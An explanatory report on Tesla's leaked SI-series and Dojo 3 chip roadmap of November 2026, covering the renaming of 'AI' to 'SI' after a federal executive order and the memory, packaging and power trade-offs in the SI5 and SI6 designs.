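# Tesla's SI chip roadmap and the plan to put Dojo 3 in space (November 2026)

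## What did Tesla announce in November 2026?

Tesla, the American electric car maker, designs its own chips for artificial intelligence. Each car it now builds has two of them, which run the driver-assistance software it sells as Full Self-Driving. Tesla wants later generations to also run Optimus, its humanoid robot. Dojo is a separate line of chips for training the driving software.

Slides that became public in early November 2026 set out Tesla's plans for both chip lines. They cover SI4, the chip in today's cars; SI5 and SI6, the next two generations; and Dojo 3, or D3, a new training chip. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", and until October 2026 Tesla called the first three chips AI4, AI5 and AI6. The two items that made the headlines were that SI6 would have 80 times the compute performance of SI4 and that Dojo 3 would have some connection with computing in space. Only SI4 is in volume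 production. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders on 3 December that SI5 would follow in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting.

### Where the slides come from

The slides reached the public through the press. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, published on 6 November 2026, credits the images to Tesla and treats the roadmap as the company's own disclosure. It also quotes a post on X whose writer had noticed the new names in "this latest presentation". No event, speaker or date for that presentation has surfaced, nor has any statement in which Tesla presents or confirms the slides. 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Tom's Hardware report, is more cautious about their origin, describing the blueprint as leaked in its headline and at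 one point calling the slides "alleged".

The memory figures help a little to date the slides. On 1 October 2026 Musk cut SI5's planned memory from 144 GB to 72 GB, and the next day he raised it to 96 GB, as cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) recounts. He also cut SI6's memory by a third, to 144 GB. The slides put SI5's memory at six times SI4's, and SI6's at nine times. If SI4 has 16 GB, as is usually assumed, those ratios give exactly 96 and 144 GB. Under the older plan SI5 would have had nine times SI4's memory, and Wccftech's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out* still gave that figure when Tesla finished the chip's design in the spring. So the slides were made or updated after 2 October. That is consistent with a genuine and recent Tesla document but doesn't prove the slides are one, since anybody could have read Musk's posts.

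### The four chips

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, and packaging is how the maker mounts and joins pieces of silicon. A multi-chip module holds several pieces of silicon on one base, and chiplets are small pieces designed to be joined this way. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast memory in stacks beside the processor.

| Chip | Purpose | Process node | Packaging | Memory | Claimed gain over SI4 |
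|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI4 (earlier AI4, HW4) | Inference; current baseline for Full Self-Driving | 5 nm on the slide; 7 nm class in press reports | Conventional single-chip package (flip-chip ball grid array) | Not disclosed; press estimate 16 GB | Baseline |
| SI5 (earlier AI5) | Inference | 3 nm class at TSMC, 2 nm class at Samsung | Multi-chip module | 6 times SI4, or 96 GB | 40 times |
| SI6 (earlier AI6) | Inference | 2 nm class | Multi-chip module | 9 times SI4, or 144 GB; one report also has 8 times | 80 times |
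| D3 (Dojo 3) | Training | Not disclosed | Chiplets, with 2.5D and 3D packaging | Stacked HBM; capacity not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Almost everything in the table is a ratio to SI4. 快科技 notes that Tesla has never officially disclosed SI4's compute performance, memory capacity or power draw, so the 80-fold gain can't be converted into an absolute figure from official data.

Tesla gave the least detail about Dojo 3 (D3), with no compute figure, memory size, process node or date. D3 would use chiplets and HBM, whereas the first Dojo joined 25 D1 processors into one wafer-sized unit with 11 GB of on-chip memory, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), a Russian account of the slides.

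The slides sort the chips by task but don't say which products would use them. Musk did so in a post of 18 January 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk restarts Dojo3 space supercomputer project* reproduces. He assigned SI4 (then AI4) to self-driving, SI5 to cars and Optimus, SI6 to Optimus and data centres, and "AI7/Dojo3" to computing in space. On 22 November he changed part of this plan, saying that Optimus and Tesla's training clusters would get SI5 first and that cars would keep SI4 for now, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw* (2026) reported.

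Tesla also planned an intermediate chip for its cars, AI4.5, which the published accounts of the slides do not mention. 박 (2026), in *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*, reported on 24 November that Musk had cut its memory from 32 to 24 GB because of high prices. Days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Tesla had scrapped the chip.

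### Slips and conflicts

The slide labels SI4 as a 5 nm chip. 快科技, following Tom's Hardware, treats this as a mistake and says that Samsung makes the chip on a 7 nm class process. The error is small, but it concerns the only chip on the roadmap that Tesla already ships in volume, so it is a mild reason to treat the other entries with caution.

One article gives SI6's memory as both nine times and eight times SI4's. Nine is almost certainly right, because SI4 has 16 GB and the article gives SI6's capacity as 144 GB, the same figure Musk had announced a month earlier. Eight times would be 128 GB, which nobody reports.

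Sources also disagree about SI5's manufacturing process and memory. The slides show TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, making one version at 3 nm and Samsung making another at 2 nm, but cnBeta, citing Wccftech, reports that both companies will use a 2 nm class process. Musk says the chip uses LPDDR5, the low-power memory found in phones. Press coverage of the slides, however, gives an estimated bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 GB per second, which assumes GDDR6 or GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. If Musk is right, that estimate is unfounded.

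The word "space" on Tesla's slide is ambiguous. ServerNews renders Tesla's description of D3 as a system optimised for the space it occupies, for training and for scaling, which would make "space" mean floor area in a data centre. The same report adds that D3 will apparently also suit conditions in outer space, with at least some versions resistant to radiation. Musk's January post is firmer evidence of a link to orbit than the one word on the slide.

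### Training, inference and where a chip has to work

A neural network turns an input, such as camera images, into an output, such as a steering command, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Running a finished network to get an output is called inference.

Training sets the parameters' values. The computer runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a training step needs about three times as much as one inference on the same data, and a training run has an enormous number of steps. The computer must also keep many intermediate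 results from the forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them. Companies train networks on thousands of linked chips in data centres and then copy the finished parameters into each car or robot.

A chip in a car works under different constraints from one in a data centre. It runs on a battery, has to shed its heat in a cramped space, and must respond within a fraction of a second because the car is moving. A data-centre chip can batch requests from many users, so it fetches each parameter from memory once and applies it to the whole batch. A car's chip processes input only from that car's cameras, so it does far less work with each parameter it fetches. But it does not need the fast, expensive links that connect data-centre chips.

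*Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports Musk's claim that SI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of products from Nvidia, the leading maker of data-centre AI chips, at around 10% of the cost. The claim is about use in autonomous vehicles and Optimus. A chip that leaves out whatever a car doesn't need might well beat Nvidia's products there but do worse in a data centre. No independent benchmark has tested SI5 in either setting.

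The two settings overlap more with each generation. SI5 could draw between 250 and 800 watts depending on the application, according to 快科技, and the upper end is high for a battery-powered robot. If SI5 also goes into training clusters, as Musk now plans, the slides' division between inference chips and a training chip describes what Tesla designed each chip for more than where it will be used.

### Counting operations

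Chip makers measure compute performance in operations per second, where an operation is usually one multiplication or one addition. TOPS means trillions of operations per second. PFLOPS means quadrillions of operations per second on floating-point numbers, which can have a fraction and an exponent. A thousand TOPS is the same number of operations per second as one PFLOPS, but the operations counted in TOPS may not be floating-point.

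The difference is the number format, or how many bits the chip uses for each number. Precision falls from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, but shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to memory, so the same chip can do more operations per second. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, especially in inference, which is why chipmakers keep moving to shorter formats. According to figures quoted by 快科技, the same Nvidia Rubin processor reaches 50 PFLOPS for inference in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, but 17.5 PFLOPS in 8-bit or 6-bit formats.

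Nobody outside Tesla knows which number formats SI6 will support, so the 80-fold gain on the slide could come partly from a switch to numbers with fewer bits. It could also come from a comparison on one favourable task.

### Memory

In much of AI, arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Two properties of memory matter here: capacity, which is how much data it holds, and bandwidth, which is how much data the chip can read from it or write to it each second.

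Suppose a network's parameters fill 48 GB and the chip must read all of them for every output. The chip can produce at most 16 outputs a second with a bandwidth of 768 GB per second, and at most 32 with 1,536 GB per second. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would not raise either limit.

Musk uses this reasoning to argue that October's memory cuts will barely affect Optimus. 박 (2026) reports in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* that, according to Musk, bandwidth limits the robot more than capacity does, and Tesla has left the planned bandwidth unchanged. She adds that this is a judgement from the design stage, which no production robot has yet tested. There is also some evidence against it. The latest version of Full Self-Driving already fills SI4's memory, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026), and a network that doesn't fit in memory doesn't run at full speed,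 whatever the bandwidth.

Three kinds of memory come up again and again in Tesla's plans:

- **SRAM** sits on the processor die itself. It is very fast, but it usually needs six transistors to store one bit, so it takes up a great deal of expensive silicon. All 25 processors in the first Dojo unit shared 11 GB of it.
- **LPDDR** is low-power DRAM, which stores a bit with one transistor and a capacitor and so packs far more into the same area. It comes as separate chips beside the processor. Its bandwidth is moderate, but it is cheap for its size and saves energy, and it suits phones, cars and robots for that reason.
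- **HBM** is DRAM as well, in stacks of thin dies with vertical wires running through them. The stacks sit right next to the processor with thousands of connections between, which gives very high bandwidth at a high price. Training chips generally use it, and D3 would too.

SI6 would use LPDDR6 as its main memory. IT之家 reports that close to half of its AI computing units would also have their own SRAM, so they could work on data stored there without waiting for the main memory.

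Even LPDDR is no longer easy to get. Operators of AI data centres have begun using it in servers to save power, and memory makers prioritise server memory because it is more profitable, 박 writes. Tesla, which needs LPDDR for its robots, therefore competes with Nvidia, which needs it for servers. After the cut, SI6 would still have 144 GB of memory, nine to twelve times as much as Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra phone.

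### Nodes, dies and packages

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. It prints many copies of a chip on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into separate dies. Names such as "7 nm" and "2 nm" once referred to a length on the chip but are now labels for successive generations of the manufacturing process, called nodes. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. Each company applies the labels in its own way, so Samsung's 2 nm is not necessarily a full step ahead of TSMC's 3 nm. This matters for SI5 because Samsung and TSMC will make different versions of it, and Tesla will want them to behave alike.

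Die size is limited by the reticle field, the area a lithography machine can expose at one time, which measures about 26 by 33 millimetres. Cost also limits size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin it. Musk told investors that Tesla could fit SI5 on half a reticle by removing outdated hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. That leaves room for two copies in each exposure.

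Chiplets are a way around both limits. The designer splits a large chip into small dies, and the foundry makes and tests them separately and packages only the ones that work. Moving data between dies is slower and takes more energy than moving it within one, and how much slower depends on the packaging. SI4 uses a conventional package, with one die face down on a small circuit board and solder balls under the board to connect it to the rest of the computer. For D3, Tesla plans to use both 2.5D packaging, which places several dies side by side on a base with very fine wiring, typically made of silicon, and 3D packaging, which stacks dies on top of one another.

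"Multi-chip module" is a looser term and doesn't necessarily mean that SI5 has several processors. Wccftech describes the photographs Musk posted in April as showing one large die surrounded by 12 memory modules, so the extra chips in SI5's module are probably memory.

### Slides, remarks and estimates

Figures for these chips come from Tesla's slides, from Musk's posts and remarks, and from journalists who try to convert both into absolute numbers. These figures often appear in the same article, but they aren't equally reliable.

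On the slides, SI5's performance is 40 times SI4's. Musk gave the same number on the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, but qualified it, saying SI5 would be 40 times better "by some metrics". EconoTimes reports that on 22 November 2026 he put the gain at about 10 times in raw computing power and up to 50 times overall if Tesla engineers the chip and its software together, and said it would vary by task. At the December shareholder meeting the figure was an order of magnitude. These figures can all be true because they measure different things, but someone who saw only the slide would expect much more raw computing power than Musk now promises.

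The estimates in TOPS are even weaker. Tom's Hardware arrived at 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for SI5 by applying the slide's factor of 40 to a range for SI4, and that range comes from a loose remark by Musk about how SI4 compares with the chip before it. TrendForce's *Musk* (2025), a news item from a market research firm, had given SI5 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, five times SI4. The two estimates differ by a factor of between three and twelve. Tom's Hardware presents its numbers as estimates, but other outlets can easily drop that label when they repeat them.

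Musk's statements are the most detailed of the three and usually the most recent, but they can go out of date quickly. The 72 GB version of SI5 lasted about a day. The slides are more deliberate and, if they are genuine, record what Tesla was planning in the autumn of 2026, but they leave out the absolute figures needed to check them.

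## Why did Tesla replace "AI" with "SI" in its chip names?

Tesla renamed the chips without changing them and hasn't publicly given a reason. The most likely explanation is that Musk adopted a term that President Donald Trump began promoting in September 2026. Trump wants people to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do so. The order doesn't apply to private companies, but five days later Musk said his other AI business would change its name to match, and by the end of October the new term was in Tesla's owner's manuals.

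### From Trump's speech to Tesla's slides

Trump proposed the change at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He told the assembly that all US documents, and he hoped the world's, would adopt the "much more accurate term" (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*). He then polled his Truth Social followers, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence", the only other option, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

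On 29 September Trump met Musk and other technology executives at the White House and signed the executive order. Accounts differ on what the executives signed. Stanciuc describes a page of the order signed by Trump and six technology leaders, including Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the executives signed a separate accord. This is more plausible because an executive order needs only the president's signature. Musk's signature therefore isn't evidence that he had promised to use the new term.

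On 4 October, Musk posted "No more AI" on X and wrote that SI was better. When a user asked whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change", according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). SpaceXAI was the AI unit of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had bought it as xAI that February, and Musk had renamed it in July.

Musk gave no date for the second change, and TechSpot pointed out that he doesn't always do what he announces, but this time he apparently did. IT之家's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026), a Chinese report of 28 October, treats the change to SpaceXSI as complete and adds that Tesla had since renamed its AI account from Tesla AI to Tesla Super Intelligence, or Tesla SI.

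IT之家 also found the new term in the owner's manuals for the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck, where "SI Computer" had replaced "FSD (Full Self-Driving) Computer" in several places. Tesla had not announced a new naming scheme, so the outlet guessed that AI5 would become SI5 and that SI6 would follow. The slides that became public in early November used those names.

The timing and Musk's posts suggest that Trump's campaign prompted the change, although the posts were about SpaceX, not Tesla. An industry trend can't explain it. In early October, TechSpot saw few people outside government using the term apart from Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta had not renamed Meta AI. Musk has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Trump, since SpaceX sells launches to the federal government, but no public evidence connects those reasons to the chip names. Tesla may also have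 chosen the name simply because "Super Intelligence" is a flattering description of its product.

### What the executive order requires

Trump's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order applies only going forward, so existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the words "artificial intelligence" until Congress or an agency amends them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

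The order gives SI the same definition that federal law already gives AI, so it creates no new category of technology. The definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes spam filters, the most advanced chatbots and Teslas that steer themselves.

Trump left the new definition to Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, who had 60 days, or until 28 November, to propose legislation. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy and AI governance professionals, the proposal has to cover a federal definition of SI, possible changes to existing laws that mention AI, and any further executive action. No submission had been reported by early December, but Kratsios did not have to publish the proposal, so he may have met the deadline without anyone outside the government noticing.

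Wiley expects the definition to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. In the speech, he presented SI as a source of economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international governance structures that could hold it back. None of those points establishes how capable a system must be to count as SI.

The order does not require Tesla to do anything. It could still influence companies indirectly, because Wiley expects agencies to use the new term in solicitations and procurement documents, and government suppliers may find it convenient to do the same. That would be a weak reason for Tesla to rename a chip it installs in its own cars.

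### The same chips under new names

SI4 is the part that Tesla first called HW4, for "hardware", and then AI4. IT之家 writes that Tesla changed HW4 to AI4 to stress that it had optimised the computer for AI, and kept HW3's name because it hadn't originally designed that computer around AI. The claim about HW3 is hard to reconcile with its chip, which already had two circuits built specifically to run neural networks. The switch to "AI" looks more like a change of branding that came too late for HW3.

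The owner's manuals give the clearest evidence that only the label has changed. Owners can identify their car's computer from an entry in the software menu, which the manuals used to call "AI Computer" and now call "SI Computer". IT之家 expects a software update to change the wording on the car's screen as well. That update would rename an AI4 computer to SI4 without changing the chip.

Tesla has even applied the new term to hardware about ten years old. A passage on climate control excludes cars with "SI Computer 2.0 or 2.5", which are the HW2.0 and HW2.5 computers that Tesla introduced in 2016 and 2017. HW3 would presumably become SI3, although Tesla has confirmed that HW3 can't support unsupervised self-driving. So the number after "SI" identifies the generation, as it did after "HW" and "AI", and "SI" itself doesn't indicate a level of performance.

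Tesla finished designing SI5 in the spring of 2026, when the chip was still called AI5 and Trump had not yet given his speech. Readers who compare articles from before and after October may think they describe two different chips, because both the name and the memory figures differ. Musk's memory cuts happened to come in the same week as the SpaceXSI announcement. Some headlines in late November still used AI5 and AI6.

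In early October Tesla changed another name in the opposite direction, replacing "Full Self-Driving" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. In the United States the software is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An exaggerated name for driving software can lead people to stop watching the road. A chip's name is less dangerous in that way, so Tesla probably has more freedom in choosing it.

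### What "superintelligence" meant before

"Superintelligence" had a fairly settled meaning in AI research long before 2026. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, and argued that it could design still better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. A program that beats all humans at chess is not superintelligent in this sense, because it can do only one thing.

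Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as a theoretical form of AI one step above artificial general intelligence, which is also theoretical and would match human reasoning. People in the industry still use the word this way. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

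SI4 doesn't come close to superintelligence. It runs networks that drive a car, which most adults can also do. More fundamentally, a chip has no intelligence of its own, because what it can do depends on the network it runs. SI6 could run larger networks than SI4, and run them faster, but their abilities would come mostly from their design and training. If anyone had a superintelligent network that fitted in a chip's memory, it would be just as capable whatever the chip was called.

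Spelling helps somewhat to tell the meanings apart, since researchers usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. But the two forms sound the same and share the abbreviation SI, and writers often ignore the difference in print. Giella's headline and the summary above Dickey's analysis both use the single word for Trump's term.

### Arguments over the term

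Trump's main argument is that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as he put it in September. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December, adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with that. The order makes a more substantial case, which Giella quotes at length. According to the order, the most advanced systems no longer just copy or automate separate parts of human thinking, and they have gone far beyond what people imagined when the old term came into use. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that the new term reflects where the industry is already heading.

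The argument has some merit. "Artificial" can mean fake as well as man-made, and the name comes from computer scientist John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, when nobody had built anything resembling a modern AI system. But the argument is about the most advanced systems, while the order applies the word to all AI systems, including spam filters. Zidkia's own definition doesn't fit today's technology either, because he describes superintelligence as the next stage of AI, which "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field."

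*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) raises the most basic objection, that the phrase is already a term of art. Some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Lawyers worry less about accuracy than about having two terms for the same thing. Federal documents may now use "SI" while state laws and a company's contracts and internal policies use "AI", and Dickey warns that the two terms won't necessarily cover the same systems in every legal setting. Wiley adds that federal language could also drift away from international industry standards.

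The government has struggled to switch from "AI" to "SI". On 8 October Trump called anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY" while the White House was still using it, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). The White House web page that carries the order has a menu with the heading "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov. On the day of his UN speech, Trump himself began a sentence with "Whoever wins AI" and then corrected it to "SI".

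Two months later Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that several agencies mixed the terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the global AI supply chain, first describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Some of this is probably harmless, since scientists may have named their projects before September and the order doesn't require changes to older documents. But anyone who wants to find everything on the subject on a federal website now has to search for both terms.

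Other politicians have refused to adopt the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order that state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to do the same starting next year. He would reserve SI for a frontier language model that has reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence", which is close to how researchers use the term.

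### Bills to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the older sense of the word. The bill would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity, Roll Call reports. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

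Roll Call covered the bill and Trump's new term in the same article but didn't suggest that one affects the other. The overlap should have little legal effect for now, because when a law defines its own terms, courts apply those definitions, and an executive order can't change them. Naming a Tesla chip SI6 would not make it illegal under the definition that Roll Call describes. There could be more confusion if Congress wrote a definition like the order's into other laws, because "Super Intelligence" would then mean nearly all AI in one statute and "superintelligence" would mean a prohibited kind in another.

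The public debate is more likely to be confused by the word. Sanders called again in early December for a ban on superintelligence, and a voter who learned the word from Trump could think he wants to ban all AI, including the software in a Tesla. Casar has said the bill would not even pause all AI systems. No poll or study has yet tested whether people make this mistake.

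## How are the SI5 and SI6 chips designed?

SI5 is a single processor die with 12 memory packages around it on a shared base. Tesla made room on the die for more neural-network circuits by removing parts of SI4 that its software no longer needed. SI6 keeps the general layout but adds fast memory on the die and uses a newer type of main memory.

Tesla hasn't published a full specification for either chip, so the details come from Musk's remarks, photographs of an SI5 sample and the November slides. The SI5 details are firmer because Tesla finished that design in the spring. SI6 was still in engineering review in June, according to IT之家.

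### What Tesla removed from SI4

Besides its neural-network hardware, SI4 has general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor, and an image signal processor, which turns a camera sensor's raw readings into a picture with natural colours and contrast. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Musk said that SI5 (then AI5) would drop the graphics processor and the image signal processor as part of a long list of deletions.

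Dropping the graphics processor and the image signal processor is reasonable. Neural-network circuits also do many simple calculations in parallel, less flexibly but more efficiently than a graphics processor. An image signal processor mainly makes pictures for people, and a neural network can learn to work from the raw sensor readings instead. However, Tesla has to rewrite any software that still relied on the old circuits.

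On the call, Musk also named the TRIP accelerators, Arm processor cores and PCIe blocks among the parts that remain, according to quotes in Tom's Hardware. TRIP is Tesla's name for the units that do a neural network's multiplications and additions. Arm cores are general-purpose processors like those in phones, and PCIe is a standard connection to other devices. Tesla hasn't said how much area the deletions saved, only that SI5 fits on half a reticle with "good margin" for the wiring between the memory and these blocks.

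Half a reticle is about 430 square millimetres, several times the size of a typical phone processor, but dies of this size still lose much less silicon to defects than full-reticle dies. If a wafer averages one defect per 10 square centimetres and any defect ruins the die it falls on, about 65% of half-reticle dies would work, compared with 42% of full-reticle dies. Tesla would then get roughly 50% more working silicon from the same wafer. Actual yields are higher because designers can often switch off a faulty section, but smaller dies still have an advantage.

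### One die and twelve memory packages

The SI5 sample has an organic substrate, a base made of layers of resin and copper, like a very fine circuit board. This substrate costs less than the silicon base that HBM usually needs. One HBM stack has at least 1,024 data wires, too many for ordinary organic wiring, while an LPDDR package typically has 32 or 64. Choosing LPDDR therefore also let Tesla use cheaper packaging.

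The 12 packages come from the South Korean company SK hynix. Each must hold 8 GB to reach the 96 GB Musk has announced. LPDDR packages of that size are common, but the GDDR7 chips in graphics cards hold 2 or 3 GB, so the announced capacity doesn't fit the earlier guess by Tom's Hardware that the memory is GDDR6 or GDDR7. Musk calls it "LP5", which could mean either LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X, the faster version that Mujtaba specifies in *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil*.

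The memory bandwidth depends on how many data wires each memory package has, which Tesla hasn't disclosed. At 9.6 gigabits per second per wire, a common speed for LPDDR5X, 12 packages would deliver about 460 GB per second with 32 wires each and about 920 GB per second with 64.

### Why SI5 could draw 250 or 800 watts

A chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so its power rises with the number of active circuits and with the clock rate, which is how often they can switch each second. Power also rises with the square of the voltage. A higher clock rate usually needs a higher voltage, so near the top of a chip's range the power grows roughly with the cube of the clock rate. If that held from 250 to 800 watts, Tesla would get a clock rate only about 47% higher for 3.2 times the power.

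That can be a good trade in a data centre, where the chip is expensive, electricity comes from the grid, and liquid cooling can carry away the heat. It would be a bad trade in a robot. Tesla's 2022 prototype of Optimus had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, which could run a 250-watt chip for about nine hours or an 800-watt chip for less than three if the motors used no power. Tesla can also lower the power by switching off some of the compute units, and the chip draws less when its units are waiting for data.

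These effects are enough to explain the range, but part of it may have a simpler explanation: the two numbers may describe different stages of the design, or one may be for a single chip and the other for a computer with two. 快科技 doesn't say where either number comes from.

Tesla may also want a different version for cars, even though they have much larger batteries than robots. After cancelling AI4.5, the intermediate chip for cars, Tesla began to consider a simplified, low-power chip based on SI5 or SI6, according to 快科技's *特斯拉自研芯片受阻？* (2026). It has not settled on a design. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026), citing The Information, reports that cars have stricter safety requirements and that Tesla might have to add safeguards so that the chips work reliably in them. The Information also describes SI5 and SI6 as meant mainly for Optimus and data centres from the start. This is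 doubtful for SI5, because in January Musk was still promising that it would make Tesla's cars "almost perfect".

### How SRAM would speed up SI6

Mujtaba reports that Tesla made compromises in SI5 to finish it sooner, and completed the design 45 days ahead of schedule. SI6 is supposed to make up for those compromises, mostly through changes to memory.

The largest change is to give close to half of SI6's TRIP units their own SRAM. Mujtaba's description of this plan is less clear than IT之家's and could also mean that SRAM takes up half of the accelerators' area. Tesla has put SRAM next to the compute units before, on the HW3 chip, where each of the two accelerators had 32 MB. SI6 would presumably have far more, but Tesla hasn't given an amount.

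Each layer of a neural network uses the results of the one before. Suppose a layer produces 50 MB of results and the main memory has a bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second. These are round numbers for illustration, not Tesla's.

1. The compute units read the layer's parameters and the previous layer's results.
2. They multiply and add, and produce 50 MB of new results.
3. If the die has no room for these results, the chip writes them to main memory and reads them back for the next layer. Moving 50 MB out and 50 MB in takes 0.1 milliseconds.
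4. If the results fit in SRAM, they stay on the die. Musk puts the effective bandwidth there at "an order of magnitude" above that of main memory, so the same two transfers take about 0.01 milliseconds.

Over 100 layers, the transfers take 10 milliseconds in the first case and 1 millisecond in the second. A camera that records 36 frames a second leaves 28 milliseconds for each frame, so the 9-millisecond difference is about a third of the time available.

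The tenfold gain applies only to data in SRAM. A large network's parameters still have to come from main memory, usually once for every output. If half of the data a network moves could stay in SRAM, total transfer time would fall by about 45%, so the chip would be less than twice as fast even if data transfer took up all of its running time.

SRAM saves energy as well. To read from main memory, a chip must activate a whole row of capacitors in another piece of silicon, amplify their charge and drive the signal through the wiring between the packages. SRAM can be less than a millimetre from the circuit that needs the data. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published widely used estimates in 2014 for the older 45 nm process. Fetching 64 bits took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules from DRAM, about 100 from a 1 MB SRAM cache and about 10 from an 8 KB one. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers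 took 0.2 picojoules. LPDDR uses less energy than the DRAM in those estimates, so the gap would be narrower in SI6, but moving data would still take far more energy than calculating with it.

### What the SRAM costs

SRAM takes up a lot of die area. TSMC has reported an SRAM density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre for its 2 nm process. At that density, 1 GB takes about 210 square millimetres, or half of a die the size of SI5. Holding all 144 GB of SI6's planned memory as SRAM would take about 30,000 square millimetres, the area of 35 full-reticle dies. Samsung, which is to make SI6, will have a somewhat different density, but not different enough to make this practical.

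So probably less than 1% of SI6's memory capacity is on the die, and it matters what Tesla's software stores there. That space is better used for results that the next layer needs immediately than for parameters that the chip uses once per frame, unless the whole network fits.

Newer manufacturing processes don't reduce the area of SRAM much, because its cells have shrunk more slowly than other circuits in recent generations. SRAM also takes up space that Tesla could have used for more compute units. Yet IT之家 reported in June that Musk expects SI6 to set a record for usable computing power per wafer, after accounting for defective chips. Using more of the chip for SRAM is compatible with that goal if many of the extra compute units would have stood idle for lack of data. Defects also do less harm in SRAM than in most circuits, because designers add spare rows that can replace faulty ones.

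### Faster main memory, but no HBM

SI6 would replace LPDDR5 with LPDDR6. The LPDDR6 standard, published in 2025, allows 10.7 to 14.4 gigabits per second on each wire, and its top speed is about 50% higher than that of the LPDDR5X assumed above. Tesla hasn't said which speed it will use or how many memory wires SI6 will have.

HBM would give much more bandwidth. Many carmakers are considering it for their next chips despite the higher cost, but 快科技 thinks Tesla is unlikely to use it in SI6. In the slides, SI6 keeps SI5's multi-chip module, which lets Tesla build on what it learns from SI5 and hold packaging costs down. LPDDR and a modest amount of SRAM suit a chip that Tesla wants to put in large numbers of robots, but are less suited to the data centres where Musk also wants to use SI6, since rival chips there have HBM.

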